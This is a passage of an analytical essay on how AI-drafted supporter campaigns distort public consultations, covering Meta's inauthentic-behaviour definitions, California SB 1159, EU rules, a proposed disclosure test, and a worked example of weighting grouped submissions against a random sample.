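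Kunst and colleagues describe two ways to see the people who take part in cyborg propaganda, in which AI rewords a central message for each real supporter. In one, they are partners, like members of a labour union, and each gives up some control over the wording for a better chance of being heard. In an authoritarian country, critics who post at the same time as thousands of others may also be safer, because the state can't easily punish them all.

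If the supporters are puppets, it is because they merely approve words that an organiser and its software have chosen. But Kunst and colleagues suggest that the main wrong may be that a hidden organiser makes the messages look independent, rather than that supporters don't write for themselves. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue that a crowd's judgement is useful only if the crowd consists of distinct individuals. They were writing about bots, which may all express one person's opinion. The argument is weaker for real supporters, because a thousand sincere supporters are still a thousand people who agree.

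Others would ignore the number of submissions and weigh the reasons given, much as US agencies must answer a significant comment however few people sent it. A campaign then gains nothing from repetition, and officials don't have to work out who organised it. But reasons alone can't settle every question. Whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle by default depends partly on what its users prefer, so someone has to find out how many prefer each.

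Ignoring numbers also discards evidence of how much people care. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon argues that public comment relies on people making some effort to express a view, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill Cabaldon wrote, describes two residents of Kent, England, who estimated they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. They then built Objector, a service that drafts planning objections in minutes. Objector helps people who don't have hundreds of hours, but a letter that took minutes is weak evidence that its sender cares a great deal.

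### Three groups using the same methods

Suppose three organisations each have 500 real members. Each uses AI to write a different comment for every member, who approves and sends it, and none of the organisations mentions its role. A disability group wants AI models to describe people in photographs to blind users. A trade body of financial advisers wants models to refer questions about personal finances to a licensed adviser. A small ideological network believes AI models deserve legal rights and wants models to say so.

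| View | Disability group | Trade body | Ideological network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising is ordinary politics | Members are scattered and may have no other way to be heard | Members could probably pay for a lobbyist | Members are free to organise, however few they are |
| Hidden direction deceives | Readers think 500 people wrote unprompted | Readers also miss a commercial interest | Readers may think the idea is spreading widely |
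| Only reasons count | Members' experiences are evidence | Examples of bad advice are useful but need checking | The claim is mostly about values, which evidence may not settle |

Willing participants aren't necessarily representative. The network's members are probably the most willing, while some advisers may have clicked "approve" because their employer asked them to. Kunst and colleagues argue that committed partisans and people attracted by rewards both end up relaying the organiser's messages. The difference still matters for a consultation, because the partisans at least believe what they send.

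A convener also cannot give the disability group's 500 comments more weight than the network's 500 just because the cause is more sympathetic. Blind users deserve special attention because the rule affects them far more than it affects other people. That would still be true if only 50 had written, and the convener can look up roughly how many blind people there are instead of guessing from the comments.

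Treating all three groups alike is fairer. The convener records each argument once, treats the 500 confirmed senders only as a minimum number of supporters, and names the organisation behind the comments. Being named does the disability group little harm, and it lets readers see that the advisers would profit from the referrals.

### Why Meta's rule leaves out identified supporters

Meta coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for campaigns it removes. An earlier, broader definition might have covered real people who hid a campaign's role.

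| Date | What the definition required | Could it cover named people who hide that a campaign wrote their posts? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | People or organisations use networks of accounts and Pages to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing | Possibly |
| October 2019 | In domestic campaigns not run by a government, fake accounts are central | No |
| 2022 | "Adversarial threat actors" use fake accounts to influence public debate | No |
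| September 2026 | Networks use false identities to mislead people | No |

The 2018 wording comes from *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* by Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) added the condition about fake accounts for domestic campaigns and explained that most of the content in such campaigns would be acceptable if authentic audiences shared it. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) then added fake accounts to the general definition. The latest wording is in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

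Rogers and Righetti stress the later change from "people or organisations" to "adversarial" actors, which they say allows much coordinated activity to stay on the platform. For campaigns by real supporters, the earlier requirement that a campaign use fake accounts probably mattered more, because a campaign by people using their own names doesn't meet it, whoever runs the campaign.

Meta has also narrowed its wider rule on inauthentic behaviour. An older version of *Inauthentic Behavior* banned using accounts to mislead people about how popular something was or where it came from, and did not require the accounts to be fake. The current version covers only inauthentic accounts, Pages and groups, and no longer mentions popularity. A thousand named supporters who post supplied text therefore seem to break neither rule.

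Meta would struggle to write a rule against coordination alone. Rogers and Righetti found 743 Facebook Pages and groups, in 19 networks, that had repeatedly shared the same links within a minute of each other. In both an anonymous influence operation and a set of Pages promoting the Daily Wire, a US media company, every member shared everything. The researchers could tell the two apart only by looking at who was behind the accounts and what they disclosed. The influence operation hid its identity. The Daily Wire Pages identified themselves but didn't disclose their link to the company, while supporters of Mexico's then president were open about their identity and their cause. The search began with accounts that had shared problematic content, so it can't show how common each kind of network is.

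In 2021, Facebook created a separate rule for groups of mostly authentic users. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) describes applying it to people linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions, who had repeatedly posted hate speech, health misinformation and incitement to violence. The rule applies only when members systematically break other policies, so it would not cover a peaceful campaign about an AI principle. Interaksyon's *Facebook cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes* quotes the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who warned that problematic behaviour often looks very similar to a social movement and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

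Meta uses its definition to help decide what to remove. A convener who applied it would find nothing wrong with any of the three invented campaigns, but a convener has milder options than removal, such as naming the organiser beside the result.

### Which laws apply to a willing sender

California passed a law on AI-generated participation after the flood of emails to the South Coast air district. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, and the governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed this year. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems will not count as "persons" under the state's main laws on public comment, meetings and records, and nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human took part.

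A woman who knowingly sends a comment that a campaign's AI wrote for her breaks neither provision, because she is a person and she did take part. The law also lets people use AI for their own dealings with an agency, provided the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation, as a single comment is. If 20,000 people each approve one comment, the limit appears to apply to each person rather than to the campaign's total.

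The law is better suited to stopping forged comments. The committee's analysis mentions a Bay Area investigation in which residents said they had never submitted comments that an air district received in their names. If someone used AI to file such comments, the new ban should apply. The Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon promoted the bill with the words "Public comment is not for sale in California". That overstates the law, because a company can still pay a firm to find supporters and write their comments, as long as the supporters agree to send them.

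Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials would have no reliable way to tell whether a comment came from AI, and might dismiss real people or question them intrusively. The law lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide. According to the committee, these tools check images, audio and video, so they may not help much with emails. Even a tool that recognised AI-written text couldn't show whether the sender agreed with it.

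European law doesn't clearly cover the willing sender either. The EU AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human editor has reviewed it. Kunst and colleagues point out that a campaign could avoid this duty by having editors look over the posts. They say a separate EU regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, partly addresses coordinated campaigns but would need a clearer test of coordination.

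They propose such a test themselves. A coordination service would have to register like a US political action committee, an organisation that raises and spends money on elections, and disclose its funding and purpose if it did all of the following:

- It writes, substantially drafts or selects what supporters post.
- It follows a central instruction that sets the timing and targets.
- It receives payment from a political actor for organising the posts.

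This is only a proposal, and Kunst and colleagues think US states are more likely to adopt it than the deadlocked federal election regulator. It would place no duty on the woman who sends the comment, but it could help a convener find out who paid for the text.

The payment condition leaves a large gap. A vendor hired by the advisers' trade body might have to register, but the disability group and the ideological network could avoid registration by having a volunteer build the tool, and a rich company could avoid it by using its own staff. A consultation run by an AI developer may also fall outside election law. The convener therefore has to ask for this information directly.

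### A procedure to announce before opening

Conveners who decide how to treat campaigns after seeing the results will be tempted to discount the ones they dislike. To avoid this, conveners can commit to the following steps beforehand.

1. State what the numbers will be used for. For example, the convener can say that the open call will supply arguments and that a random sample will show what share of the population agrees.
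2. Ask participants whether an organisation prompted them, whether it supplied any text and whether anyone offered a reward. Ask organisers who paid for the campaign. Promise not to discard a comment because of the answers.
3. Publish the results with and without grouped submissions, and explain how staff formed the groups.
4. Put surprising findings to a fresh random sample, using the same wording as the open call. Define "surprising" in advance, for example as any proposal whose support changes by more than ten percentage points when staff leave out the grouped submissions.
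5. Allow appeals for a fixed period. Participants can dispute their place in a group, and organisations can deny running a campaign. Someone who did not do the grouping should decide, and the convener should publish any corrections.

The developer should also say in the opening statement how much of the decision is still open. Kunst and colleagues warn that a consultation with no binding effect can legitimize a platform's power instead of limiting it. A developer can promise to publish the sample's result and explain any decision that goes against it, but it need not promise to adopt whatever wins.

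Appeals are necessary because any method of grouping will sometimes link people who acted alone. They also protect organisers, since a false claim that a charity ran a hidden campaign could damage the charity more than losing the vote would.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer consults the public on principles for its models and announces these five steps. One proposal, backed by the financial advisers' trade body, is "The model should refuse questions about personal finances and refer the user to a licensed adviser." Of the 5,000 participants, 2,400 support it. Most supporters say on the form that the trade body prompted them. Staff group together 2,200 submissions that used the trade body's text, and 2,150 of these are in favour.

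| Source | In favour | People | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open input | 2,400 | 5,000 | 48% |
| Open input without grouped submissions | 250 | 2,800 | 9% |
| Follow-up random sample | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

Leaving out the group changes support by 39 points, so the developer puts the proposal to a random sample of adults. Of the 1,000 who answer, 6% are in favour. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

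1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points, so support among adults is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. The 48% has no comparable margin, because the participants chose themselves. By the odds formula from the turnout example, supporters were about 14 times as likely as other people to join the open consultation.

The margin of error does not account for people who ignored the survey. Suppose the developer had to invite 2,500 adults to get 1,000 answers. Support among all 2,500 could be 48% only if 76% of those who didn't answer were in favour, compared with 6% of those who did. Non-response could move the estimate by several points, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points.

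The 9% is not an estimate of public opinion either. It is slightly above the sample's range, perhaps because staff missed part of the campaign or because other people interested in the subject also took part.

Forty people then appeal, saying they wrote their comments without help, and the reviewer agrees with 30 of them. If all 30 support the proposal, support without the group rises to 280 out of 2,830, or about 10%. The other two figures stay the same.

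The developer could publish this statement: "In our open consultation, 48% of participants supported this proposal. A trade body supplied the text of 2,170 submissions, and about 10% of the other participants supported the proposal. In a random sample of 1,000 adults, 6% supported it, plus or minus 1.5 points. We will not describe the proposal as the public's preference."

The developer still has to answer the advisers' arguments. If a dozen advisers show that the model quotes out-of-date tax allowances, the developer can correct the error or have the model give the date of its information, without needing majority support for either change.

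If the disability group's proposal had produced the same percentages, the 6% would be a much weaker reason to reject it. If 1% of adults are blind, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten blind people, and the margin of error for their views could be as much as 31 points. The developer should survey blind users separately and ask the general sample about harms to other people, such as a loss of privacy for people in the photographs. Staff would then have to weigh a large benefit to a few people against a smaller harm to many, and explain their choice.
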